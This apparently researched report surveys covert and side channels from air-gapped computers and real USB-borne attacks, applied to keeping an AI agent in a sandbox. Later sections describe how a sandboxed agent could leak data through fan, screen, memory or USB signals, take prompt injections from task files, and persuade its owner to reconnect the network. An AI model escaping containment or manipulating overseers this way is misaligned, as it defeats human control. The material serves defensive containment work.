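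The researchers found the same information in small voltage changes on the laptop's metal parts. They recovered a key by measuring these changes on the metal shield at the far end of a 10-metre network cable. This worked regardless of what data the cable carried or whether its port was switched on. If the owner of our laptop disables the network port but leaves a cable plugged in, the cable can still carry this leakage out of the room.

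### Identifying keys from a recording

Typing is easier to record than a voltage regulator, because keystrokes are loud and microphones are common. In *A Practical Deep Learning-Based Acoustic Side Channel Attack on Keyboards* (Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad, 2023), a neural network identified 95% of a laptop's keystrokes from a recording made by a phone 17 cm away, and 93% from a recording made with Zoom.

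The conditions were favourable because the researchers used one MacBook for both training and testing, and pressed each of 36 keys 25 times in a row instead of typing normally. The Zoom meeting had only one participant and was recorded on the same laptop, so the sound didn't have to reach anyone else's computer.

In the master's thesis *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards*, Maurya (2026) tested how well different methods identify keys from the sound of typing on an unfamiliar keyboard. The thesis used recordings of 53 people typing on 37 laptop keyboards. The table shows the share of keys each method identified correctly.

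| Method | Keyboards used in training | New keyboards |
|---|---|---|
| Best single existing model | 95.3% | 58.1% |
| Best combination of existing models | 97.3% | 66.2% |
| Maurya's method | 98.9% | 81.3% |

The existing models did badly on new keyboards because they had partly learned the sound of each keyboard instead of the differences between keys. Maurya's method filters out much of the keyboard's own sound and trains the model to ignore the rest. In most of its remaining mistakes, the model confused neighbouring keys.

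A language model can correct many of these mistakes. GPT-4 raised the share of error-free sentences from 42.6% to 72.8%. Language models also increased the share of human-like passwords recovered without error by 8 to 12 percentage points. The gain for random passwords was at most 3 points, because they have no pattern for the model to use.

I would treat the sentence results with caution. If 81.3% of keys are correct and the mistakes fall at random, only about one in eight ten-character strings should be error-free. Yet 42.6% of whole sentences are correct, so the mistakes must be concentrated in a few recordings or the sentences must be very short. Participants also typed "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", which a language model can complete from memory.

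Other changes in conditions also reduce accuracy. Maurya found that the compression used in internet calls greatly reduced accuracy, though further processing recovered much of the loss. In the main tests, the model received recordings already cut into separate keystrokes. When Maurya shifted the cuts by up to 30 milliseconds, accuracy on new keyboards fell to 69.6%. Harrison and colleagues cite an earlier study in which touch typing reduced accuracy from 64% to 40%.

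### Which defences work?

Changing the software stopped the attack on GnuPG. Genkin and colleagues worked with its developers, who released a fix on the day the attack became public. One effective method combines each encrypted message with a random number before decrypting it, then removes the random number's effect from the result, so the attacker can no longer control the numbers in the calculation. The method takes extra computing time, and it doesn't stop a listener from telling which of several keys the laptop is using.

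A more general approach is to write programs that perform the same operations whatever the secret is, so that their sound, timing and power use don't depend on it. This has to be true of the whole calculation. GnuPG's developers had already made one step run regardless of the secret to stop a different attack, but this made the acoustic attack easier because the step repeated more often and more regularly.

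In a Q&A about the attack, Genkin, Shamir and Tromer (2013) argue that software fixes are often cheaper than preventing leakage in hardware, because hardware has to protect every calculation, even though most aren't secret. However, such a software fix protects only the program that has it, so fixing GnuPG doesn't stop the picture on the screen from leaking.

Distance weakens all these signals, but no single distance is safe against every receiver. NATO has three levels of protection for equipment, depending on whether an eavesdropper could get within about 1, 20 or 100 metres. An attacker can extend the range cheaply, as the plastic dish shows. Cables can also carry a signal much farther than air does, so secure installations put filters on them.

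Metal shielding blocks radio waves, and engineers can calculate how much a given enclosure needs. It may do little against sound, which can escape through the openings that let in air to cool the computer. Genkin and colleagues recorded the sound of a laptop through a metal mesh made to stop radio signals from leaking through such openings. Covering the mesh with cardboard eliminated the sound, but would also have blocked the air. Soundproofing can help an eavesdropper who has hidden a microphone inside the room. American officials found that it removed echoes and made the recording clearer.

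Masking noise has to resemble the signal it hides. Ordinary room noise is mostly lower in pitch than the useful part of a laptop's whine, so an attacker can filter it out. Giving the processor extra work failed to hide the whine and lowered its pitch, which could make it easier to record. A strong enough noise across all the relevant frequencies would work, but it would be unpleasant to sit next to. Harrison and colleagues report that fake keystrokes hide real typing during calls better than white noise does, because software is good at removing white noise.

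### What leakage means for a sandbox

Passive leakage mainly threatens the secrets inside a sandbox. Someone in the next room might use signals from a laptop's screen to read a confidential document, or record its owner typing a password. Deleting programs from the sandbox wouldn't prevent this, because the signals come from hardware the computer needs to work.

Leakage doesn't by itself let the agent choose what to send. For that, the agent would need a covert channel.

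An agent could also pick up information that other users' programs unintentionally reveal. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes earlier research in which a program without administrator rights read a graphics processor's power and temperature sensors and could identify the type of language model another user was running. NVIDIA responded by recommending that operators turn off these readings when customers share a processor or use it for confidential work. The host should withhold the readings from a sandbox, since an agent with enough rights could turn them back on from inside.

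Genkin and colleagues suggested that a program with access to a microphone might use it to pick up the sound of secret calculations elsewhere on the same computer. They didn't test this, but it is another reason to remove the laptop's microphone and unplug any headphones.

The owner can also remove some sources of leakage. A computer without a monitor has no screen image to reconstruct, and an owner who types passwords on another machine, out of the agent's hearing, doesn't reveal them to the agent. How much more the owner needs to do depends on who can get close to the computer. The recent attacks whose ranges are known worked within a few metres, so they are a bigger concern for a laptop in a shared office than for a server in a locked room.

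## Does a computer with no speaker and no radio stay silent?

A computer with no speaker and no radio can still send messages, because its other parts give off noise and radio waves. A program can control some of these emissions by varying the computer's workload, and so use them as a covert channel.

Researchers have demonstrated more than twenty of these channels on air-gapped computers. Many come from Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, who have spent over a decade finding ordinary computer parts that can send signals they weren't designed to send.

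### Sound without a speaker

Some organisations remove all audio hardware from air-gapped computers, a measure called an audio gap, so that malware can't send data as sound. Guri (2024) got around this in *PIXHELL Attack* by using the screen. A monitor's coils and capacitors can whine like a laptop's, and the sound depends partly on the picture, because bright pixels draw more power than dark ones. Malware that controls the picture can therefore control some of the noise. Guri reports receiving text and other data from 2 metres away.

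The tests covered three monitors and a television at up to 20 bits per second. Guri measured how clearly the signal stood out from background noise, which is only a rough guide to how many bits would arrive correctly. The results were uneven, and one monitor's signal was weaker at half a metre than at one metre. Anyone looking at the screen could see the pattern. Making the pattern almost black hid it from a distance but made the sound much weaker, so Guri suggests an attacker might wait until the user has gone home.

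*PIXHELL* (Guri, 2025) lists other parts that can make sound, such as fans, hard disks, CD drives, power supplies and inkjet printers. The paper also notes that a computer may have no working audio because someone removed the hardware, a driver is missing or the operating system withholds permission. The screen can still make noise in all these cases because it doesn't use the audio system.

Fans are among the slowest ways to send data. In Fansmitter, software makes a fan speed up and slow down, and a nearby phone picks up the change in sound. Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos (2022), in *A High-Speed, Long-Distance and Wall-Penetrating Covert Channel Based on EM Emanations*, list a rate of 0.25 bits per second and a range of 8 metres. Xiao, Feng and Han, in *Turning GPU into an FM Radio*, give the same rate but a range of only 1 metre. Zhan and colleagues say they estimated some of their numbers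 from descriptions of the experiments, so these second-hand ranges are rough. They list 50 bits per second and 5 metres for POWER-SUPPLaY, which makes sound with a computer's power supply.

A speaker has the advantage of making sound too high for people to hear. In *SmartAttack*, Guri (2025) used a smartwatch to receive such sound and reported ranges of more than 6 metres and rates of up to 50 bits per second. Both the computer and the watch had to run the attacker's software. Reception depended on the angle of the watch, and the wearer's body could block the signal.

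The SmartAttack error rates probably come from very short messages. They mostly rise in steps of about 4.2%, or one bit in 24, which suggests that each test sent about 24 bits. At 50 bits per second, a laptop's message failed completely at 8 metres but arrived without errors at 9 metres, so the exact limits aren't very reliable.

Guri writes that physically removing audio hardware eliminates acoustic channels. It does eliminate this one, but PIXHELL needed no audio hardware in the sending computer.

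### Radio waves without a radio

A regular electrical pulse, called a clock, keeps a computer's memory operations in time. The clock gives off radio waves, and using the memory changes them slightly. In *BitJabber*, Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos wrote a program that used this effect to send up to 300,000 bits per second, with fewer than 1% of the bits wrong. The program needed only ordinary user rights, because every program has to use memory.

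BitJabber reached that speed with the antenna close to the computer. The researchers still received 100,000 bits per second through a 15 cm concrete wall, with an error rate below 0.5%. Computers in metal cases gave a usable signal up to about 3 metres away. When a case had a tempered glass panel instead of a metal one, a strong signal reached more than 8 metres.

In *When LoRa Meets EMR*, Shen, Liu and colleagues gave up speed for distance. Their method, EMLoRa, also uses memory, but it borrows from LoRa, a radio technology that lets low-power sensors send short messages a long way. They decoded signals from up to 250 metres away. In another test, they received a signal in a public area 120 metres from the building containing the computer. The highest rate Zhan and colleagues list for EMLoRa is 14 bits per second.

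Most of this research assumes that the attacker can put a special receiver near the computer. *TEMPEST-LoRa* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a video cable can instead produce signals that ordinary LoRa equipment accepts. The signals reached a commercial LoRa receiver up to 87.5 metres away, or carried up to 21,600 bits per second over a shorter distance. The method assumes that the computer's Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and wired network hardware has been removed, and it works while the monitor looks switched off. LoRa receivers are already common in cities and factories, and many forward messages over the internet.

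Changes in a processor's power use can also produce radio waves. In *COVID-bit*, Guri (2022) used a phone or laptop with a $1 antenna to receive data sent this way from at least 2 metres away.

Computers that run AI models often contain graphics processors, whose large currents produce magnetic fields. Xiao and colleagues sent data by controlling these fields with a program that had ordinary user rights, a method they call MagWhisper. A $3 magnetic sensor 10 cm from the computer received about 133 bits per second. At 35 cm, 5.5% of the bits were wrong. The program also produced radio waves, which a directional antenna picked up from 14 metres away when the computer had no shielding. Magnetic fields can pass through some shielding that blocks radio.

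Electronics can also receive radio signals by accident. Staat, Davidovich and Paar (2025), in *Talking to the Airgap*, tested 14 small devices with no radio, including a drone and several cryptocurrency wallets. The metal tracks on their circuit boards worked as antennas, and every device could detect a radio transmission. One test board received 1,000 bits per second from 20 metres away without errors. Earlier ways of sending data into an air-gapped machine mostly relied on a sensor such as a microphone or camera.

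The attacker in this case needs low-level control of the device and detailed knowledge of its hardware. The researchers tested small embedded devices, so their results don't show that a laptop could receive signals the same way.

### Signals through USB power

*SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) describes a way to send messages from a computer that doesn't need sound and can work without a radio receiver. The researchers used software to change the power settings of USB devices or switch them on and off. They read the message from the charging status of a connected phone, or by watching a device such as a mouse. They also received radio signals from the USB cable, but with the antenna touching it.

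SPECTER is slow and depends heavily on the equipment. Phones received 0.2 to 0.25 bits per second. The researchers also tried a mouse, keyboard, webcam, headset adapter and USB hub. Three of these worked on a Windows laptop, the fastest at 1 bit per second, but none worked on an Ubuntu Linux desktop. The mouse stopped responding whenever the software disabled it, which a user would probably notice. The method also requires administrator rights.

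### How the methods compare

The table gives the greatest distance and the greatest rate for each method, though researchers often measured the two in separate tests. The figures for fans and power supplies come second-hand from Zhan and colleagues.

| Method | Part and medium | Greatest distance | Greatest rate, in bits per second | Needed at the receiving end | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
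| Fansmitter | Fan, sound | 8 m | 0.25 | Microphone | Keep phones and other microphones away |
| POWER-SUPPLaY | Power supply, sound | 5 m | 50 | Microphone | Keep phones and other microphones away |
| PIXHELL | Screen, sound | 2 m | 20 | Phone or laptop running the attacker's software | Keep phones and laptops away, or add masking noise |
| SmartAttack | Speaker, sound | Over 6 m | 50 | Smartwatch running the attacker's software | Remove the speaker |
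| BitJabber | Memory, radio | Over 8 m | 300,000 | Antenna and software-defined radio | Metal enclosure |
| EMLoRa | Memory, radio | 250 m | 14 | Software-defined radio | Very strong shielding |
| TEMPEST-LoRa | Video cable, radio | 87.5 m, or 132 m with a software-defined radio | 21,600 | LoRa receiver or software-defined radio | Keep receivers out of range |
| MagWhisper | Graphics processor, magnetic field | 35 cm | 133 | Magnetic sensor | Keep other equipment at a distance |
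| SPECTER | USB power, charging status or visible behaviour | Connected phone, or line of sight | 1 | Phone, or a person or camera watching | Ban phones and restrict USB devices |

Sending a page of text, roughly 16,000 bits, would take about 18 hours with a fan, 13 minutes with a screen, and a twentieth of a second with BitJabber at full speed. The fan could send a 128-bit encryption key in less than nine minutes. The slow methods are therefore useless for large files, but they could leak a password or a key.

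Researchers proposed most of these countermeasures without testing them. Choi and colleagues say theirs still need evaluation. Zhan and colleagues did compare metal and glass cases, and they cite an earlier study in which a metal shield weakened a computer's signals without eliminating them.

Some of the other proposed countermeasures run on the computer that is sending the signal. Guri suggests software that looks for suspicious patterns on the screen, and an audio driver that filters out sounds too high to hear. Zhan and colleagues suggest a program that uses memory irregularly to disturb the signal. An agent with administrator rights could turn off software like this, but it couldn't lift a ban on phones in the room.

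### What the experiments take for granted

All the experiments begin with the researchers' software already running on the computer. For an outside attacker, getting it there is usually the hard part, and might take an infected USB drive, a compromised supplier or help from an employee. An agent in a sandbox can already run software, because developers put it there to run code. It would also have enough rights for BitJabber, EMLoRa and MagWhisper, but would need administrator rights for SPECTER.

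The agent's software also has to control the part that sends the signal. In a virtual machine, the screen and USB ports may exist only in software, and there may be no graphics processor. The agent's programs still use the host's real memory, but Zhan and colleagues ran BitJabber on ordinary desktop computers, so their results don't show how well it would work from a virtual machine on a busy host.

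The experiments also need a receiver within range that someone has set up to recognise the signal. An agent doesn't have one by default, and it can't carry a phone into the room or install software on a smartwatch it has no connection to. Even with TEMPEST-LoRa, where the receiver may already be in place, somebody has to collect the messages and recognise them. The agent would need outside help, probably arranged in advance.

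The agent also wouldn't know whether anyone had received its message. In SPECTER, for example, the receiver can't confirm that a message arrived or ask for it again. Staat and colleagues showed that some small devices can receive a reply by radio, but only from someone nearby with a transmitter.

Researchers usually test these methods in conditions that suit the signal. Yu, Fu and colleagues say that an ideal radio environment and stationary equipment make memory-based attacks "less convincing". Shen and colleagues note that earlier radio methods assumed the sending program had the processor to itself, whereas other programs on a real computer would interrupt it. EMLoRa adjusts to these interruptions, partly by slowing down.

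Error rates vary greatly with the computer, the equipment and the surroundings. GSMem, an earlier method that used memory, had a reported error rate of 0.087% at 1,000 bits per second. When Zhan and colleagues tried it with cheaper equipment in an ordinary office, the error rate was 4.67%. Through a concrete wall it was 38%, not much better than guessing, which would get half the bits wrong. With a second computer, the error rate through the wall was only 5.5%. Zhan and colleagues think this computer gave off stronger signals, had a metal case that blocked them less effectively and faced less interference.

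An agent would meet some of these favourable conditions by chance. It may work through the night with nobody watching and have a computer to itself. But it can't choose where the computer stands, quieten the room or move the receiver. Zhan and colleagues say that servers give off signals about as strong as those from desktops, so a data centre isn't safe just because it uses different machines. But the noise of the other servers would probably make a fan or screen hard to hear there.

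### Do these channels matter outside the laboratory?

People who doubt the importance of this research argue, with good reason, that most of the channels are too slow or too short-ranged to be worth the trouble, and that there is no well-documented case of an attacker using one. Guri cites a review by the security company ESET of more than 15 toolkits designed to attack air-gapped networks, all of which used USB storage to move data. BadBIOS, the best-known report of malware communicating by sound, remains unconfirmed.

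The argument about speed is weaker than it used to be. BitJabber can send a large document in seconds, and EMLoRa can reach a street outside the building, though no method in the table does both. Range and speed also matter less if the attacker wants only a key and can leave a receiver in place overnight.

People usually explain the lack of real cases by saying that nobody would expect to detect these channels. They create no network traffic, and few organisations monitor sound, radio waves or USB power settings for hidden messages. Shen and colleagues built two kinds of detector for EMLoRa and found that a receiver could pick up its signal from much farther away than either detector could.

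*USBee* (Guri, Monitz and Elovici, 2016) mentions a leaked catalogue from the US National Security Agency that included USB connectors with hidden radio transmitters. This is some evidence that the agency wanted to get data out of air-gapped computers by radio, but it also suggests that the agency preferred a purpose-built transmitter to the weak signals that software can produce with ordinary parts.

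A covert signal may leave no trace, but the malware that sends it has to be on the computer. Investigators examined the tools in ESET's review, and every tool moved data on USB drives. That is better evidence against the use of covert signals than the fact that nobody has overheard one. Investigators may still have missed the most skilful attackers, and about 15 examples can't rule out a rare technique.

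The simplest explanation is that attackers used USB drives because USB drives worked. If so, they didn't need these channels, and the record isn't evidence that the channels don't work. An attacker facing a computer with no usable USB ports might choose differently.

An agent is already running software on the air-gapped computer but can't put a receiver in the room, while a human spy can easily carry a phone past the computer but may struggle to get software onto it. The lack of known attacks by people is therefore weak evidence of what an agent might try, but the agent's need for outside help seriously limits what it could achieve. For most sandboxes, these channels should be a low priority, well behind ordinary network access and USB drives. They matter more if the sandbox contains a short, valuable secret and strangers can get near it, or if someone nearby might want to help the agent.

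### What can the laptop still send?

Taking out the laptop's speaker did remove a capability. The agent can no longer use a speaker to send sound that people can't hear, unless someone plugs in headphones or another speaker.

The laptop can still make noise. If it has a fan, the agent may be able to send a message by varying the fan's speed, though extremely slowly. The screen's noise might also carry a message, but Guri tested separate monitors and a television, so the results don't show how much noise a laptop's built-in screen makes. Only a nearby microphone could pick up such a message, so the owner's phone on the same desk is a bigger risk than a stranger in the street.

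Deleting the wireless driver achieved much less, because an agent with administrator rights might be able to replace it. If the agent did so and could join a network, it would have an ordinary connection, faster and more reliable than any of the methods in the table, and no reason to send messages through the laptop's memory.

If the owner also took out the wireless chip, the agent would be left with accidental radio signals. Zhan and colleagues say that the memory in thin laptops such as MacBooks gives off weaker signals than the memory in desktops, because it uses less power and is better shielded. But Shen and colleagues' experiments included laptops, so using a laptop doesn't rule out these signals. If the laptop is connected to a monitor, the video cable is another possible source, which the owner can remove by unplugging it.

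The owner should therefore take out the wireless chip before worrying about the memory. After that, the easiest precaution is to keep phones, smartwatches and other computers out of the room while the agent is running. This wouldn't stop someone with a good antenna on the other side of the wall, but that person would have to know the agent had something to send.

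## How has malware crossed air gaps in practice?

Malware has nearly always crossed air gaps on USB drives. The person who plugged in the drive usually had an ordinary reason to use it and didn't know it carried malware.

### ESET's review of 17 toolkits

ESET (2021) counted 17 toolkits in its December review of the known malware for air-gapped networks, four of which became known in the first half of 2020. The review included only toolkits with a hidden way to pass information between an isolated computer and the attacker without a network. Sound or radio would have qualified, but all 17 toolkits used USB drives, and ESET found no confirmed or suspected use of a covert physical channel.

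All the toolkits attacked Windows computers and did some spying. More than 75% relied on malicious shortcuts or on autorun, a Windows feature that can start a program when someone plugs in a drive. The oldest known sample dates from 2005, according to SecurityWeek.

About half the toolkits could only send information out. Their operators couldn't give them new instructions, so the malware collected whatever it was programmed to collect. The others could also receive commands on a USB drive, though most supported only a few. Most toolkits passed data through a second infected computer that was connected to the internet. A few seem to have depended on an accomplice at the site.

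The figure of 17 out of 17 is slightly uncertain. ESET had no samples of three of the toolkits and knew them only from leaked documents. It also says in one place that "all" the toolkits moved data on USB drives and in another that "practically all" did.

USB cases may also be overrepresented among known attacks because of how companies find malware. ESET relies on reports from its software on customers' computers, and an isolated computer can't send them. A toolkit that uses a connected computer as a relay is therefore easier to notice than one that transmits to a radio receiver in the next room.

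### A worm on classified networks

In October 2008, an analyst at the US National Security Agency noticed a program on a classified military network trying to contact its creator. The program was Agent.btz, a worm (malware that copies itself from one computer to another). Nakashima (2011) reports in *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* that it had infected a network for secret material and another for top-secret intelligence. Afghanistan had the most infections.

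Thumb drives carried the malware across the air gap, but officials never established whose drive brought it in first. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a drive that someone plugged into a military laptop in the Middle East. Lynn later said the person was moving data from the unclassified network to the classified one, according to the US Center for Homeland Defense and Security (CHDS). Officials told Nakashima that somebody had probably used a drive at an internet café first. Investigators collected thousands of drives, many of them infected, before they gave up looking for the original.

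Some people who cleaned up the infection doubted that spies were behind it. Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, points out that Agent.btz was a variant of a worm that the security company Symantec had rated very low risk. Lynn agreed that it wasn't the most capable threat but thought this made the military's failure to stop it more worrying.

Officials found no evidence that Agent.btz had reached its controllers or sent them any documents, though one officer told Shachtman that it was unclear whether information had got out. The classified networks had almost no connection to the public internet, so the worm may have been unable to contact its controllers. If so, the air gap kept documents from leaving even after the worm had crossed it. The military still needed nearly 14 months to remove the worm.

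### Stuxnet and the contractors

Stuxnet sabotaged centrifuges that enriched uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. Their control computers had no internet connection. According to Zetter's *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World’s First Digital Weapon*, the attackers first infected outside companies they believed had links to the nuclear programme. They expected the companies' employees to unknowingly carry the malware into the plant on flash drives.

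Kaspersky's *Stuxnet Patient Zero* (2014) identified the first five victims, all of which developed industrial control systems or supplied parts for them. One version of Stuxnet reached the first of these companies hours after the attackers finished building it. Kaspersky thought this was too fast for a USB drive and that the attackers had probably infected the company another way.

*More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an analysis that explains why contractors were useful targets. Their security was weaker than the plant's, and they would eventually bring their own equipment inside. The attackers didn't have to break through the plant's firewalls or its data diodes, hardware that lets data pass in only one direction.

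Some journalists have reported that a recruited insider was also involved. In 2019, two of them wrote that a mechanic working for Dutch intelligence had released Stuxnet at Natanz, according to Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program*. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant later identified the person as a Dutch engineer who installed equipment containing the malware in 2007, according to Aksunger's *Dutch National Sabotaged Nuclear Facility in Iran* (2024). In both this account and Zetter's account of the contractors, the malware entered with someone the plant had let in, and they could both be true because Zetter's concerns a version released in 2009.

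Between June and November 2009, the number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell by 984, to 3,936. Zetter says it isn't known how much of this drop the new version caused and how much an earlier one did. Stuxnet also collected information about engineering projects on the computers it infected, but the sabotage didn't require that information to get out.

An engineer at one of the contractors came close to discovering Stuxnet in July 2009. He wrote on a Siemens forum that all his company's computers had the same fault, which spread when he moved files on a flash drive but not when he used a CD or DVD. He suspected a virus, but he and his colleagues scanned their machines and found nothing. Almost a year later, a Belarusian security company found Stuxnet while investigating computers in Iran that kept crashing.

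By then Stuxnet had spread well beyond its target. Threatpost's *Stuxnet’s First Five Victims Provided Path to Natanz* reports that Kaspersky suspected much of this spread began at a large steel company with links to dozens of other businesses.

### Carrying files back out

ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) gives the clearest account of malware moving in both directions across an air gap. It describes attacks by a spying group called GoldenJackal on a South Asian embassy in Belarus, where ESET detected the group's tools in 2019 and 2021. The group also repeatedly attacked a government organisation in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024.

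The embassy attack depended on people using the same USB drive on a connected computer and an isolated one. Someone plugged an infected drive into the isolated computer and opened what looked like a folder. The malware then saved a description of that computer to the drive and sent it to the attackers when the drive returned to the connected computer. On its next trip to the isolated computer, the drive carried programs the attackers had chosen, which ran without anyone having to click on anything.

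Files probably came out the same way. SecurityWeek quotes ESET as saying it saw one of the group's tools on a connected computer, where it took files from a USB drive and sent them to the attackers' server. ESET inferred that another component had copied files from the isolated computer to the drive.

ESET found an unfamiliar set of tools in May 2022 and couldn't tell whose they were. The attackers then used a program similar to one that researchers had already linked to GoldenJackal, and this led ESET to the 2019 embassy attack.

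Investigators know much less about Ramsay, a toolkit that ESET reported in May 2020. It collected Word documents, PDFs and ZIP files, and ESET said that one of its components seemed designed for air-gapped networks. CISO MAG's *Ramsay* reports that ESET found the toolkit because someone in Japan had uploaded a sample to VirusTotal, a public service that checks files for malware. ESET could see few victims. SecurityWeek's *‘Ramsay’ Espionage Framework Can Exfiltrate Data From Air-Gapped Networks* says that attackers may have hardly used it, or that its victims may have been on isolated networks where ESET couldn't see them.

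ESET also couldn't determine how Ramsay's operators retrieved the files, according to Schneier (2020). That is hard to reconcile with the statement in ESET's 2021 review that all 17 known toolkits, presumably including Ramsay, moved data in and out on USB drives. ESET may have learned more by then, or inferred the route from how Ramsay spread.

Attackers are still developing tools of this kind. Park (2026), in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, describes a North Korean group's campaign, which the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. The group's malware uses removable drives to carry commands to isolated computers and bring data back. A decoy document in Arabic suggests that the targets were people interested in North Korea's view of the news. Park names no victim and reports no confirmed theft from an isolated computer, so the campaign is evidence of the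 group's intent but not of its success.

### BadBIOS

In October 2013, the security researcher Dragos Ruiu described malware called BadBIOS that infected the firmware that computers use to start up. He said that it worked on several operating systems and that infected computers could communicate through their speakers and microphones, using sound too high for people to hear.

Robert Graham of Errata Security went through BadBIOS's reported abilities one by one and thought they were plausible, but Paul Ducklin of the security company Sophos said the story might be an elaborate hoax. Ruiu then published data from the affected computers, and the people who examined it found only normal data. Nobody else has shown that BadBIOS existed.

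Within weeks, other researchers demonstrated that laptops could exchange data by inaudible sound over about 20 metres. This made one part of Ruiu's story more believable, but it wasn't evidence that his computers had done it. Ruiu said BadBIOS spread on USB drives, so even if his whole account was true, sound wasn't needed to get the malware onto a clean computer.

ESET's review mentions alleged sightings of attacks that used covert physical channels, but says that there was no public, peer-reviewed analysis of such a case. The BadBIOS claim therefore remains unproven, and after so many years without a working sample, there is little reason to rely on it.

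### What an isolated computer still needs

An isolated computer in regular use still needs files or servicing from outside. At Natanz, contractors installed and serviced the control systems. American officers used thumb drives to download combat imagery and share reports. The embassy's staff evidently had some reason to move a drive between a connected computer and an isolated one. In each case the attackers used a route that the organisation needed for its own work, so closing it would have stopped some of that work.

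Security updates create a similar problem. ESET counted more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handled shortcuts, all of which Microsoft had patched within the previous decade. An air-gapped computer can't download such patches, so somebody has to carry them in, probably on the kind of drive that attackers use. Refusing all updates would avoid that risk but leave the old flaws exposed to malware on the next drive that anyone plugs in.

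Results also have to come out, and someone permitted to handle them can take out more than they should. The American military improved its defences after Agent.btz, but a huge quantity of classified material still reached WikiLeaks, in a leak that required no malware. Nakashima noted in 2011 that the government had charged an Army intelligence analyst with the leak, and a court-martial convicted the analyst, Chelsea Manning, in 2013.

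### Controlling drives and transfers

The Pentagon responded to Agent.btz by banning thumb drives worldwide from November 2008 to February 2010. The ban removed the worm's main means of spreading. However, the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon computer networks attacked* reported that many officers wore drives full of important information around their necks, and that the ban made it harder to share information in war zones. The Pentagon later lifted part of the ban because it had other protections.

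Written guidance mostly recommends narrower controls. MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Physical Medium*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, advises organisations to turn off autorun and restrict removable media where they don't need them. It also suggests software that detects and blocks the copying of sensitive data to USB devices. NIST's catalogue of security controls for American federal systems, SP 800-53, tells agencies to ban portable drives that have no identifiable owner. For systems that need stronger protection, it adds checks on the tools and media that maintenance staff bring in.

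These measures would have made several of the attacks harder. Checking contractors' equipment directly addresses the route Stuxnet took, and turning off autorun was one of the standard ways to contain the worm behind Agent.btz. But a scanner finds only the malware it can recognise, and the engineer who noticed Stuxnet's effects in 2009 scanned his computers without finding it. Turning off autorun doesn't help when a person opens the malicious file, as happened at the embassy. An approved drive with a known owner can still pick up malware from the owner's other computer.

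The effectiveness of these restrictions also depends on where they are enforced. Software that blocks copying to a USB drive can hinder malware, but if it runs on the isolated computer, malware with administrator rights might turn it off. A guard who collects drives at the door doesn't depend on that computer. But the guard can't judge every file on an approved drive, and may let a contractor through unchecked when a repair is urgent.

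### When the software inside is an agent

An air-gapped AI sandbox needs the same kinds of transfer, because tasks have to go in and answers have to come out. Suppose the owner of a laptop has removed its wireless chip and unplugged every cable. The owner copies the task to a USB stick, plugs it into the laptop, and later uses the same stick to take the answer to an everyday computer. GoldenJackal relied on the same pattern, except that here the owner put the software on the isolated side from the start.

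Task files can carry instructions as well as information. GoldenJackal needed malware on the isolated computer to act on whatever arrived on the drive, but an agent can act on the text itself. If the owner copies in a document that a stranger wrote, it could contain a prompt injection, which a malware scanner might miss because the file contains no malicious program. The air gap would still prevent a live exchange between the stranger and the agent, because each reply would have to wait until the owner next carried the drive across.

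When the USB stick leaves the sandbox, it can hold any file the agent had permission to write. The owner can reduce the risk by accepting only plain text, opening it on a computer that doesn't matter much, and never running a program from the stick. Using a separate stick for each direction also prevents the agent from leaving something on the one that brings in the next task. These precautions are much less useful if the task was to write a program, because the owner intends to run it.

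Plain text still leaves a way out through the person who reads it. The malware in these cases relied on habits that people already had, such as opening a folder or lending a drive to a colleague. Unlike that malware, an agent can explain why someone should do something unusual, and the owner reads its answer expecting it to be useful. If the agent reports that it can't finish without a network connection, the owner may give it one. The agent could also ask the owner to put the laptop's speaker back in, which it can't do with a command.

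We can't estimate from the air-gap cases how often such a request would work, since none of the malware tried to persuade anyone. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests, which is some reason for concern. However, most of those requests were presumably routine, and people might be more careful about reconnecting a computer that someone had deliberately isolated. They might also be less careful near a deadline, when the agent's explanation is reasonable and the restriction is delaying the work.

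Even if the agent needs the network for exactly the reason it gives, an owner who restores access is acting on the advice of the software that the removal was meant to restrict. It would be safer for the owner to decide before the agent starts which restrictions can change, and to have someone who hasn't been working with the agent approve any exception. That person could still make a mistake or read a misleading summary, but convincing the person who most wants the task finished would no longer be enough.

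An agent that can only choose between two options has much less room to persuade a reader than one that writes a long report. It also has less room to hide a message for somebody else who will see the answer, as with the bill in Lampson's example. An owner who needs a long report can still choose who reads it and what those readers have the authority to change.

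## Which measures put a physical limit on what can get out?

Metal enclosures, power filters, distance, masking noise, data diodes, cutting cables and removing power can all put a physical limit on what leaves a computer. They act on the signal or on the hardware that carries it, so an agent can't reverse them by running a program. Most slow a leak without stopping it, and each depends on something about the hardware or the room staying the same.

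| Measure | What it limits | What must stay true |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting cables | Signals in wires and optical fibres | No cable remains, and nobody plugs one in |
| Metal enclosure | Radio, light and much airborne sound | The door stays shut, the openings don't leak, and no receiver is inside |
| Power filter | Fast signals on a power cable | Every power cable has a filter, and no wire bypasses it |
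| Distance | The strength of signals that travel through air | Nobody brings a receiver closer |
| Masking noise | How much of a signal a receiver can make out | The noise stays on, covers the right frequencies and is unpredictable |
| Data diode | The direction of data on one link | No other link runs the opposite way |
| Removing power | Everything the computer sends | No battery or second power supply remains |

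### How much can a weak signal carry?

The Shannon–Hartley formula gives the highest rate at which a noisy path can carry data reliably:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the channel capacity in bits per second. B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies the signal can use, in hertz. S is the power of the signal at the receiver, and N is the power of the noise there.

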